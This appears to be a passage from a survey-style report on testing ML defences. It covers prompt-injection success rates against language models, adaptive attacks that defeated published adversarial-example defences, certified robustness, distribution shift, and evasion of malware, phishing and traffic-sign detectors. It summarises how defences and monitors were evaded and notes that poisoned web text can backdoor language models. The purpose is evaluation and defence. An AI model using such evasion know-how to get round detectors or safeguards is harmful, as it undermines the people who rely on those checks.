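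General ability explains little of the difference in resistance between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on a test of difficult science questions, but their attack success rates in the competition were 8.5 and 4.8 percent. Across all the models, the correlation between test scores and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

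*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that a model uses to prepare compliance paperwork. The mean attack success rate was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent for the older GPT-4o and 89.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with published parameters. Four kinds of injection each worked on Sonnet 5 at most 5 percent of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked far more often to produce that average. The 10.7 percent can't be compared with the 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from a different test.

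Even within one study, the rate can depend on how runs are judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a language model judged 19.6 percent of attacked runs to be compromised, while a fixed set of rules gave 15.4 percent. The agents rarely resisted by refusing openly, which happened in at most 1 percent of runs for any model.

Rando and colleagues' complaint about reproducibility also still applies. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), researchers cannot rerun most adaptive attacks on new models because the developers of those attacks withhold the code for fear of misuse. Repeating the competition partly solves this, since human participants can attack any new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists further rounds up to August 2026. But the organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so a fall in the success rate between rounds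 could reflect better models or harder scenarios.

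## How can a defence be tested before attackers meet it?

Every test of a defence leaves out some attacks, and one of those may work. The usual remedy is to have skilled people attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies tested 32 published defences this way and found that 30 offered less protection than their builders had reported, and many offered none.

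### Why known attacks give only an upper bound

Suppose researchers test a classifier $f$ on $N$ images with a set $A$ of attacks. They can then report

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a\in A}\,\mathbb{1}\big(f(a(x_i))=y_i\big)$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the altered image that attack $a$ makes from image $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. An image counts only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in the set. A new attack can remove images from the count but cannot add any, so $R(A)$ falls or stays the same as the set grows. True robust accuracy is the value it would reach if the set covered every change within the budget.

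Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend combining attacks image by image, so that a defence fails on an image if any of the attacks fools the model. Suppose a model labels 1,000 images correctly and two attacks each fool it on 300 of them, with 100 images in common. Either attack alone reduces accuracy to 70 percent, but an attacker who can use both fools the model on 500 images and reduces accuracy to 50 percent.

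Another weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that the builders know what is in it. They can adjust a defence until those attacks fail without making any others harder. Real attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place, and an adaptive attack imitates this. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and anything else the threat model allows. If the builders then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, because the old one was designed for the previous version.

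One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but failed attacks don't prove that a defence is robust, however many there are, because the attackers may not have been good enough.

### The record of broken defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors, which try to recognise and reject altered images. The detectors came from the first seven papers to propose them. One caught 98.5 percent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger on average.

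Knowledgeable attackers evaded all ten detectors, but one was harder to evade. It ran the classifier repeatedly with random variations and flagged images on which the answers differed. It still caught 60 percent of the altered images in the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner worked out why their attack had performed badly, redesigned it and succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. On the CIFAR-10 images, evading it took changes about five times as large as before, though a person still couldn't see them.

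Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Most attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradient to find changes to an image that will make the model misclassify it. Seven of the nine defences interfered with this search by making the gradient close to zero, erratic or random. Images that could fool the models still existed, but the attacks failed to find them, and the builders mistook that failure for robustness. Better search methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

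Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more of their new defences adaptively. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 recent defences and got past all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no defence. They needed no new techniques and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". Many builders had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how their own differed. Others had made their attacks too complicated, or had the attack maximise a quantity that could rise without the model making a mistake.

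| Study | Defences examined | Defences that failed at least partly | Typical error in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | The attack was weak or ignored the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7 | The attack's search stalled |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | The attack had been adapted to a different defence |

Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 out of 13 result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. However, they did not choose the defences by outcome, and they reported every case. All but one of the teams that built the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. The 2018 figure is more representative because it covers every defence at the conference that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof.

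Both defences that survived in 2018 used adversarial training. One had claimed only about 15 percent accuracy at roughly half the usual perturbation budget. The other was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose model still classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. After years of better attacks, the figure on the public leaderboard RobustBench is only slightly lower, at 44.04 percent for a model from the same paper.

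The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which makes testing depend on a few experts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could carry out these attacks. Their agent broke 75 percent of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13 percent of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21 percent of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

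### A checklist for evaluation

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues collected the field's advice in a set of guidelines, observing that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. The main recommendations from these studies fit on a short list:

- State the threat model, with numbers. Athalye and colleagues give the example of claiming 90 percent accuracy when no colour value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access.
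- Attack the finished defence adaptively, using the strongest methods available, and do it again after every change to the defence.
- Run sanity checks on the attacks. An attack should do at least as well when it has more knowledge, more steps or a larger budget, and with an unlimited budget it should always succeed. If random guessing finds errors that a careful search missed, something is wrong with the search.
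- Report how many legitimate inputs a detector rejects as well as how many attacks it catches.
- Use more than one data set, including a difficult one.
- Release the code and the trained model, so that other people can attack them.

The fourth and fifth items come from failures in the 2017 study. On CIFAR-10, detectors that had caught nearly all altered digits had to reject 40 percent of ordinary images to catch 70 percent of altered ones. A phishing detector with those rates would block 40,000 of every 100,000 legitimate pages.

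The sanity checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their warning signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat a clean result as proof that a defence did more than obstruct the attacker's search. The paper finds this unjustified, particularly for defences that add random noise to a network.

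Compliance with the list has improved unevenly. Builders released code for three of the ten detectors in the 2017 study and shared it for all 13 defences in the 2020 study, at least on request. But few of the model-extraction papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in 2025 stated a threat model. Despite good practice, the 13 defences in the 2020 study also had weaknesses that their builders had missed, though sharing the code made these easier for others to find.

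### What RobustBench adds and misses

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and their results depend on who carries them out. RobustBench therefore tests every model with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. It accepts only certain kinds of model, so that these attacks are likely to work properly. Its maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

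On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to the usual 8 steps out of 255, the first-ranked model correctly classifies 93.68 percent of unaltered images and 73.71 percent of attacked ones. An ordinary model on the same list scores 94.78 and 0.0 percent. The leaderboard also shows that some published defences don't work, with four scoring below 2 percent under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best score under attack is only 42.66 percent.

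AutoAttack, the standard test, found the lowest known accuracy for 82 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. Other attacks have lowered the score by more than one percentage point for only four models. AutoAttack may therefore be accurate for most models of the permitted kinds, although perhaps no one has tried hard to break some of the 82.

The exceptions matter because they include models near the top. The 75.28 percent that Bunzel recorded for the most robust CIFAR-10 model was an AutoAttack score, and an adaptive attack has since reduced it to 73.10. That model consists of the current first-ranked model plus a component meant to dampen the effect of altered pixels. RobustBench lists the same component on two other models, with a similar result (robust accuracy in percent):

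| Underlying model | Without the component | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ranked first | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ranked fourth | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ranked first | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, the component appeared to improve each of the three models by between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under adaptive attacks, all three did slightly worse than the original models without it. The original models may not have faced equally well-tailored attacks, so the component may not do harm, but there is no longer evidence that it helps.

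RobustBench also covers only a narrow range of threats. Its main rankings concern small changes to images under two norms, and earlier results showed how badly a model can do when the norm changes. A high rank is little evidence of how well a defence would work in a detector of phishing pages or malware. In July 2026 Bunzel noted that the newest model on the list dated from 2024 and that the image sets hadn't changed for years.

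### What adversarial training costs

Almost every model near the top of the leaderboard uses adversarial training. This takes a lot of computation because developers have to generate new attacks throughout training, and the resulting defence is weak if those attacks are weak. One of the defences that failed in 2018 combined adversarial training with an extra component that obstructed the attack used in training. Under a better attack, its accuracy was 30 percent, compared with 47 percent for adversarial training alone.

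Training against attacks also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. For example, suppose the wording of a page identifies phishing correctly 95 percent of the time but is easy to change, while the age of the domain is right 85 percent of the time and is hard to fake. A detector that relies on wording fails completely once phishers change their wording, while one that relies on age stays at 85 percent. The training pushes a model towards features like age, which can lower its accuracy in normal use. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, and add that there are similar trade-offs between robustness and fairness.

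The apparent loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The first-ranked robust CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model on the same leaderboard, but that ordinary model is smaller and was trained on less data. The robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found, which is 99.50 percent accurate.

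Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, so Bunzel also compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on the larger ImageNet photographs. About half of the matches were approximate, and with exact matches only, the gaps were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points. Bunzel took many of the ordinary models' scores from other papers, which used their own training methods, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gaps are too large to be explained this way.

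Both kinds of accuracy can still improve at the same time. The listed model from the paper by Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14 percent on unaltered images and 44.04 percent under attack. The current leader scores 6.5 points higher on unaltered images and almost 30 points higher under attack. Part of the improvement came from 300 million synthetic images that its developers added, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. With more data and computing power, a developer can apparently make a model robust with less loss of accuracy on unaltered images, though an ordinary model would probably benefit from the same resources.

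### Proofs instead of attacks

A certified defence gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, where an attack gives an upper bound. The lower bound is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer. For one small network on RobustBench, researchers have both:

$$32.24\% \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; 32.64\%$$

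No future attack within the budget can push this network's accuracy on the test images below 32.24 percent. The small network gives up accuracy for this guarantee, getting only 44.73 percent of unaltered images right. The first-ranked model does much better under every attack anyone has tried, but its listing includes no lower bound, so nobody knows how far a new attack could reduce its accuracy from 73.71 percent.

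Formal verification, in which software analyses every input within the budget at once, can provide such proofs. Vassilev and colleagues report that it needs a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only certain mathematical operations.

*Randomized smoothing* avoids these problems by treating the classifier as a black box. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the original image slightly, the collection of noisy copies hardly changes, so a label with a large majority remains the most common. The larger the majority, the larger the change the system can provably withstand. The method works with any classifier and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, with image sets as large as ImageNet.

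The guarantee is that the label stays the same for any change to that image within a certain straight-line distance. It doesn't ensure that the label is right, so a system can be provably stable in giving a wrong answer. Some images produce no clear majority and get no useful guarantee. In practice the system estimates the majority from a limited number of noisy copies, which leaves a small, controllable chance that the guarantee is wrong. The noise also lowers the system's accuracy.

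A proof also doesn't cover anything outside its threat model. A certificate for small straight-line distances doesn't protect against someone who rotates a picture or adds a thousand words to a web page. Tested defences have the same limitation. The proof only shows whether a cleverer attacker could succeed under the same rules.

### Is worst-case testing too pessimistic?

Most attackers don't know everything about the system they face, and a defence that fails against an expert with full (white-box) access may still stop a less capable attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines how the protection provided by nine defences varies with the strength of an adaptive attacker without white-box access. A system owner who expects mostly such attackers needs this kind of information and can't get it from a white-box test.

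Researchers who test defences usually also refuse to limit the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a model more robust. Nasr and colleagues wouldn't call a defence computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Both positions make sense when a defence is claimed to make attacks impossible, but a phisher with small profits may well give up if each page costs ten times as much to disguise. The owner of a phishing detector could reasonably pay for a defence that only raises the phisher's costs.

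It is hard to know how long a defence will continue to make attacks harder. Once one attacker works out how to beat it, others can copy or buy the method, and secrets about the system's design eventually leak. The injection competition showed that attacks found on one model often work on others. An owner who relies on attackers lacking knowledge or resources therefore has to keep checking that they still lack them, for instance through red teaming or bug bounties.

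Some of the broken defences also failed against weaker, more realistic attackers. Carlini and Wagner first tested each of the ten detectors against an attacker who didn't know it existed, and six were much less effective than their builders had believed. One of the 2018 defences had a reported accuracy of 80 percent under white-box attack, but only 67 percent on altered images that its builders had prepared on a different model. By the field's sanity checks, the builders should have treated that result as a warning sign before anyone else attacked the defence.

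It is sensible to test a defence first against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because stronger attackers can do everything this one can. If the defence fails, they will beat it too, and the builders can stop there. If it passes, the next test is a competent white-box attack. A defence that withstands this is unlikely to fall to weaker attackers with the same goal and budget. Only a defence that passes the first test and fails the second needs a more detailed study of what attackers know and what resources they have. One example is the detector that caught 98.5 percent of altered digits from an unaware attacker and none from an informed one. Its usefulness depends almost entirely on how long it stays secret.

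## Why do test results fail to carry over to deployment?

Robust accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, is an average over test inputs, so even a defence that withstands a competent white-box attack may do worse in deployment, for four separate reasons. The world may change after the test, for instance when banks redesign their login pages. The test may never have resembled the work the system does. The model may be only one part of an ML system, and the other parts may soften or magnify its mistakes. Attackers may also respond to whatever the owners deploy. A phishing detector can suffer from all four problems at once, and its owners may notice only that it misses more phishing pages than it should.

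### When the world changes by itself

Suppose the builders of a detector count its errors on 10,000 held-back pages. If those pages are a random sample from the source that future pages will also come from, the measured error rate $\hat{e}$ is probably close to the true rate $e$. With at least 95 percent confidence,

$$|\hat{e} - e| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.014$$

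A measured error rate of 3 percent would then mean at most about 4.4 percent in use. This holds for any kind of detector, but it lapses when pages start to come from a different source. How much of the test result is still useful depends on what has changed. With $x$ for a page and $y$ for its correct label, researchers distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Test results that still hold |
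|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, $P(x)$ | The correct label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Error rate on each kind of input |
| Label shift | The share of each class, $P(y)$ | What each class looks like, $P(x \mid y)$ | Detection rate and false alarm rate |
| Concept drift | The correct label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Possibly the mix of inputs | None for certain |

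Suppose the detector misjudges 2 percent of English pages and 12 percent of Portuguese ones. On a test set with 90 percent English pages, its overall error rate is 3 percent. If the owners start selling it in Brazil and 70 percent of the pages are Portuguese, the rate rises to 9 percent, although the detector is as good at each language as before. This kind of change in the mix of inputs is called covariate shift. Owners who know the new mix can calculate the new rate without labelling any more pages, unless the mix includes a language that the test left out.

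Label shift occurs if phishing triples in tax season while phishing and legitimate pages look the same as before. The detector still catches the same share of phishing pages and wrongly blocks the same share of legitimate ones. But its overall accuracy changes, and a larger share of its alarms are real.

Concept drift occurs when the correct label for the same features changes. Suppose a bank lets an old domain lapse, and a criminal buys it and puts up an exact copy of the old login page. The detector receives the same features as before, but the correct label is now "phishing". The detector's owners can't discover this from the features alone and need new labels. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) applies it whenever a model becomes obsolete because incoming data differ from the training data.

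Mathematical guarantees also differ in how well they hold after a shift. A robustness certificate is a proof about one image and one model, so it remains valid, but after concept drift the provably stable label may be wrong. The share of images with a certificate is measured across the test set, so it can fall under covariate shift. Differential privacy holds under all three kinds of shift because its guarantee does not depend on where the data come from.

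### One attack in 10,000

A test can also misrepresent a system's work from the start, often because it contains far more attacks than the system will meet in use. Consider a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of legitimate events. If $\pi$ is the share of events that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99\,\pi}{0.99\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

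On a balanced test, $\pi$ is one half and 99 percent of the alarms are real. Now suppose that the detector's error rates stay the same but only one event in 10,000 is an attack. A million events then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 events produce 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the alarms are real.

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they interpret an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of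 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson had to assume how often intrusions happen, but the conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor doesn't depend on the exact figures. In the example with one attack in 10,000, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.98 to 0.99 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 9 percent.

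Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms even if half of them were real. But if each alarm only sends a page to a slower, more careful check, the detector has reduced a million pages to about 10,000 and missed one attack in a hundred, which could be very useful.

Attacks aren't rare everywhere. Pendlebury and colleagues note that most network traffic is harmless but most downloaded program files are malware. They found estimates that 6 to 18.8 percent of Android apps are malware, and chose 10 percent. They also increased the share of malware in their test data by removing harmless apps. As expected under label shift, the detectors still caught the same share of the malware, and a larger share of their alarms were real.

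### Training on the future

The main purpose of that study was to measure the effect of ignoring time. Researchers commonly test a malware detector by shuffling all their apps, then training on nine tenths and testing on the rest, repeating this until every app has been in the test set once. Malware comes in families of similar programs. After shuffling, the training set is likely to contain at least one member of each family, including families that first appeared after some of the test apps came out, whereas a deployed detector can only be trained on malware that already exists.

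Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware.

| Test design | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90 percent malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10 percent malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
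| Malware and harmless apps from different periods, 10 percent malware | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016, 10 percent malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the realistic test in the last row, DREBIN caught on average about 48 percent of each month's malware and MaMaDroid about 20 percent. The third row shows a less obvious mistake, which is to use harmless apps that are all newer than the malware. A detector can then score well by recognising features of a newer Android version, without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

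Unrealistic tests can also rank systems in the wrong order. Pendlebury and colleagues compared three malware detectors. MaMaDroid ranked first by the best scores in the original papers but last in the realistic test, where a neural network came first with a score of 0.64. Even the 10 percent malware share in their test may be too high, since it is based on apps in stores. People install some apps far more often than others, and malware probably makes up a smaller share of the apps that a detector on a phone checks.

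### What 30 papers got wrong

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few of the many learning-based intrusion detectors that researchers had produced were running in real networks. They argued from experience, without a new experiment, and one reason they gave was that real network traffic is extremely varied. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) draw on this point in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* to warn that an alarm threshold chosen on test traffic may perform very differently on a live network.

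Arp and colleagues also measured how common such problems are. They defined ten pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, in full or in part. Data that didn't represent the real problem affected 90 percent of the papers. In 73 percent, training used information that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future. More than half had an inadequate threat model, and more than half relied on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits.

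Arp and colleagues chose the papers to cover a range of topics, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field. The percentages also depend on reviewers' judgments about what counts as a pitfall. When Arp and colleagues asked the papers' authors about the findings, 49 of 135 replied, and their agreement averaged 63 percent. All 49 accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the problems.

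A malware detector can do well in tests partly by learning where its data came from. Most apps in one large public collection of Android apps come from Google's store, but most of those that many virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues trained the detector DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4 percent of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6 percent. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, because harmless apps so outnumbered malicious ones that a program calling every app harmless would have been 91 percent accurate.

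Research on language models has similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports at least one pitfall, in full or in part, in every paper on language models and security that it examined. The papers discussed only 15.71 percent of their pitfalls, compared with 22 percent in the study by Arp and colleagues. The two studies used different lists of pitfalls, so the lower figure does not show that researchers have become less candid. However, nothing suggests that the earlier warning solved the problem.

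### From stickers to cars

Even a representative test of a model may be a poor guide to how the system containing it will behave. Gao and colleagues note that a movement that works for one robot arm may be impossible for another. Wang and colleagues' survey of world models describes a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path through it and then reacts too late to stop. In that case, the other parts of the system turn a small error into a collision. Other parts of a system can also cancel an error, and research on road signs has examples of both effects.

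An early experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) used black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a different sign. The attack worked in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. But the researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew everything about it. It also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first.

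Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same images and videos through two standard object detectors, which locate and label objects. The detectors recognised the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the attack worked less well because a detector never frames a sign precisely, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to one of the two detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success against one commercial car's system in real driving.

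A test on one car is weak evidence about cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, and prepared each on two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both. The group ran each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, detector, car and sign three times.

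The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with a published rate of 89.8 percent failed against every car, while the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest rate at 18.9 percent, accounted for one of the two successes.

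### Why a car's memory matters

Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars behaved as if the sign were still there, because they store a sign once they have detected it. This makes sense for ordinary driving, since a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign.

For an attacker, memory changes what counts as success. Divide the approach to a sign into $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and suppose an attack works in each period with probability $p$, independently of the others. An attack that hides a real sign has to work in every period, while one that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to work only once:

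$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

If $p$, the chance of success in each period, is one half, then over five periods hiding a sign succeeds 3 percent of the time and faking one succeeds 97 percent of the time. A researcher who averaged over video frames would report 50 percent for both. The same reasoning lowers the success rates of attackers with full knowledge of the model. Against a detector it was designed for, the method of Eykholt and colleagues hid a sign in 56.8 percent of frames on average, but in only 10 percent at distances of 5 to 10 metres. After accounting for the system's memory of earlier detections, Wang and colleagues estimate that the method succeeds 6.6 percent of the time.

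Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack. Attacks fooled only one car, which had memory. The commercial models may differ too much from the public detectors used to prepare the attacks, but nobody outside the companies can check.

The test conditions may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, while at 30 miles per hour it takes about four. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack has a 90 percent chance of working in each second, the attack would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10 percent of the time at 5 miles per hour and 66 percent at 30. These attacks may therefore be more dangerous on a road than in the test. Fake signs might be more dangerous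 still, but on the cars Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs.

### How attackers respond

Attackers search for changes to a model's inputs that cause errors, and they keep the ones that work. Ordinary drift in the inputs, by contrast, happens without regard to the model, and some of it makes the model's task easier.

The phishing detector caught 98 percent of pages in testing. If each week half of the phishers whose pages it blocks switch to a design that gets through, it will catch 49 percent after one week and about 12 percent after three. Real phishers may switch more slowly, or may never learn which designs worked, but a test on data from before deployment can't measure how they will respond to the detector.

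Attackers also invalidate the corrections that work for simpler shifts. The owner of a phishing detector can recalculate its error rate after covariate shift because the correct label for each kind of page has stayed the same. The owner can also trust the detection rate after label shift because phishing pages look the same as before. A phisher who copies the wording and layout of legitimate pages undermines both assumptions.

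Pendlebury and colleagues describe adversarial machine learning as a worst case of drift that someone causes deliberately. Their data can't show how much of the decline in the two malware detectors came from attackers. Malware authors had reason to avoid detection during those years, but Android and its legitimate apps were changing too. Attackers may therefore have caused only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 that shuffling had hidden.

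### What retraining gains and risks

Retraining on new data helps a great deal with both kinds of change. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained their detectors every month, either on all new apps or on a small share whose classifications were least certain. The scores are monthly F1 scores averaged over two years.

| New apps labelled | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (about 1 percent) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
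| 7,189 (about 10 percent) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1 percent of the apps brought more than half of the possible gain. Labelling by hand is slow. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label about 80 apps a day, so labelling them all would take 900 days, longer than the two years in which they appeared. Even full retraining left both detectors well below their scores in the shuffled test. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, also concludes that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

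Attackers can also corrupt the new data, and frequent retraining means that a phisher's false reports take effect sooner. Labelling only a few items takes less work, but each wrong label does more harm. Seventy wrong labels would be 0.1 percent of the 71,988 in the table but about 10 percent of the 709.

Owners of a malware detector can wait for more reliable labels, but then its training data will be out of date. Virus scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite, and Arp and colleagues recommend delaying labelling until then. Owners who followed this advice strictly would never train on malware less than about a year old. Those who retrain every month have to accept that some labels will later turn out to be wrong, either by accident or because an attacker manipulated them.

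Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale, because newly collected web text may include a few hundred poisoned documents, which can be enough to create a simple backdoor. *Chasing Shadows* lists poisoning through web text as a pitfall, and none of the papers it examined discussed this risk.

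## Do real attackers behave as published threat models assume?

Most published attacks on classifiers rely on the model's gradient. At a research seminar in July 2022, participants from industry kept objecting that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector.

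### What reached the analysts' queue

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning to compare the appearance of web pages with the real websites of brands such as PayPal. The detector flags a page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is high, and treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, and users can still open them in the meantime.

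Sources disagree about how many pages the company's detector could not classify with confidence. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives 4,600, while the slides for Apruzzese and colleagues' paper give about 9,000 for July 2022 alone. The larger figure has better support, because two later studies that share authors with the paper also mention more than 9,000 missed pages in one month. The smaller figure may count only part of the queue.

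The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set, so ordinary distribution shift could explain the detector's trouble with them. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and collected 100 pages that seemed designed to evade detection. Two researchers recorded the apparent trick or tricks on each page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the counts: 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and 13 had no logo at all. None of these techniques requires computing a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades.

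It is less clear that the phishers were trying to fool a model. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could say which. Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from a security company were poorly made.

The queue is also a poor source of evidence about sophisticated attackers. A phisher who had computed the ideal change would have pushed the detector's confidence down to "low", and the page would have passed as harmless without reaching an analyst. The 100 pages therefore show that simple tricks can get a page past automatic blocking, but not how often phishers use better ones. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than the slides, where the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

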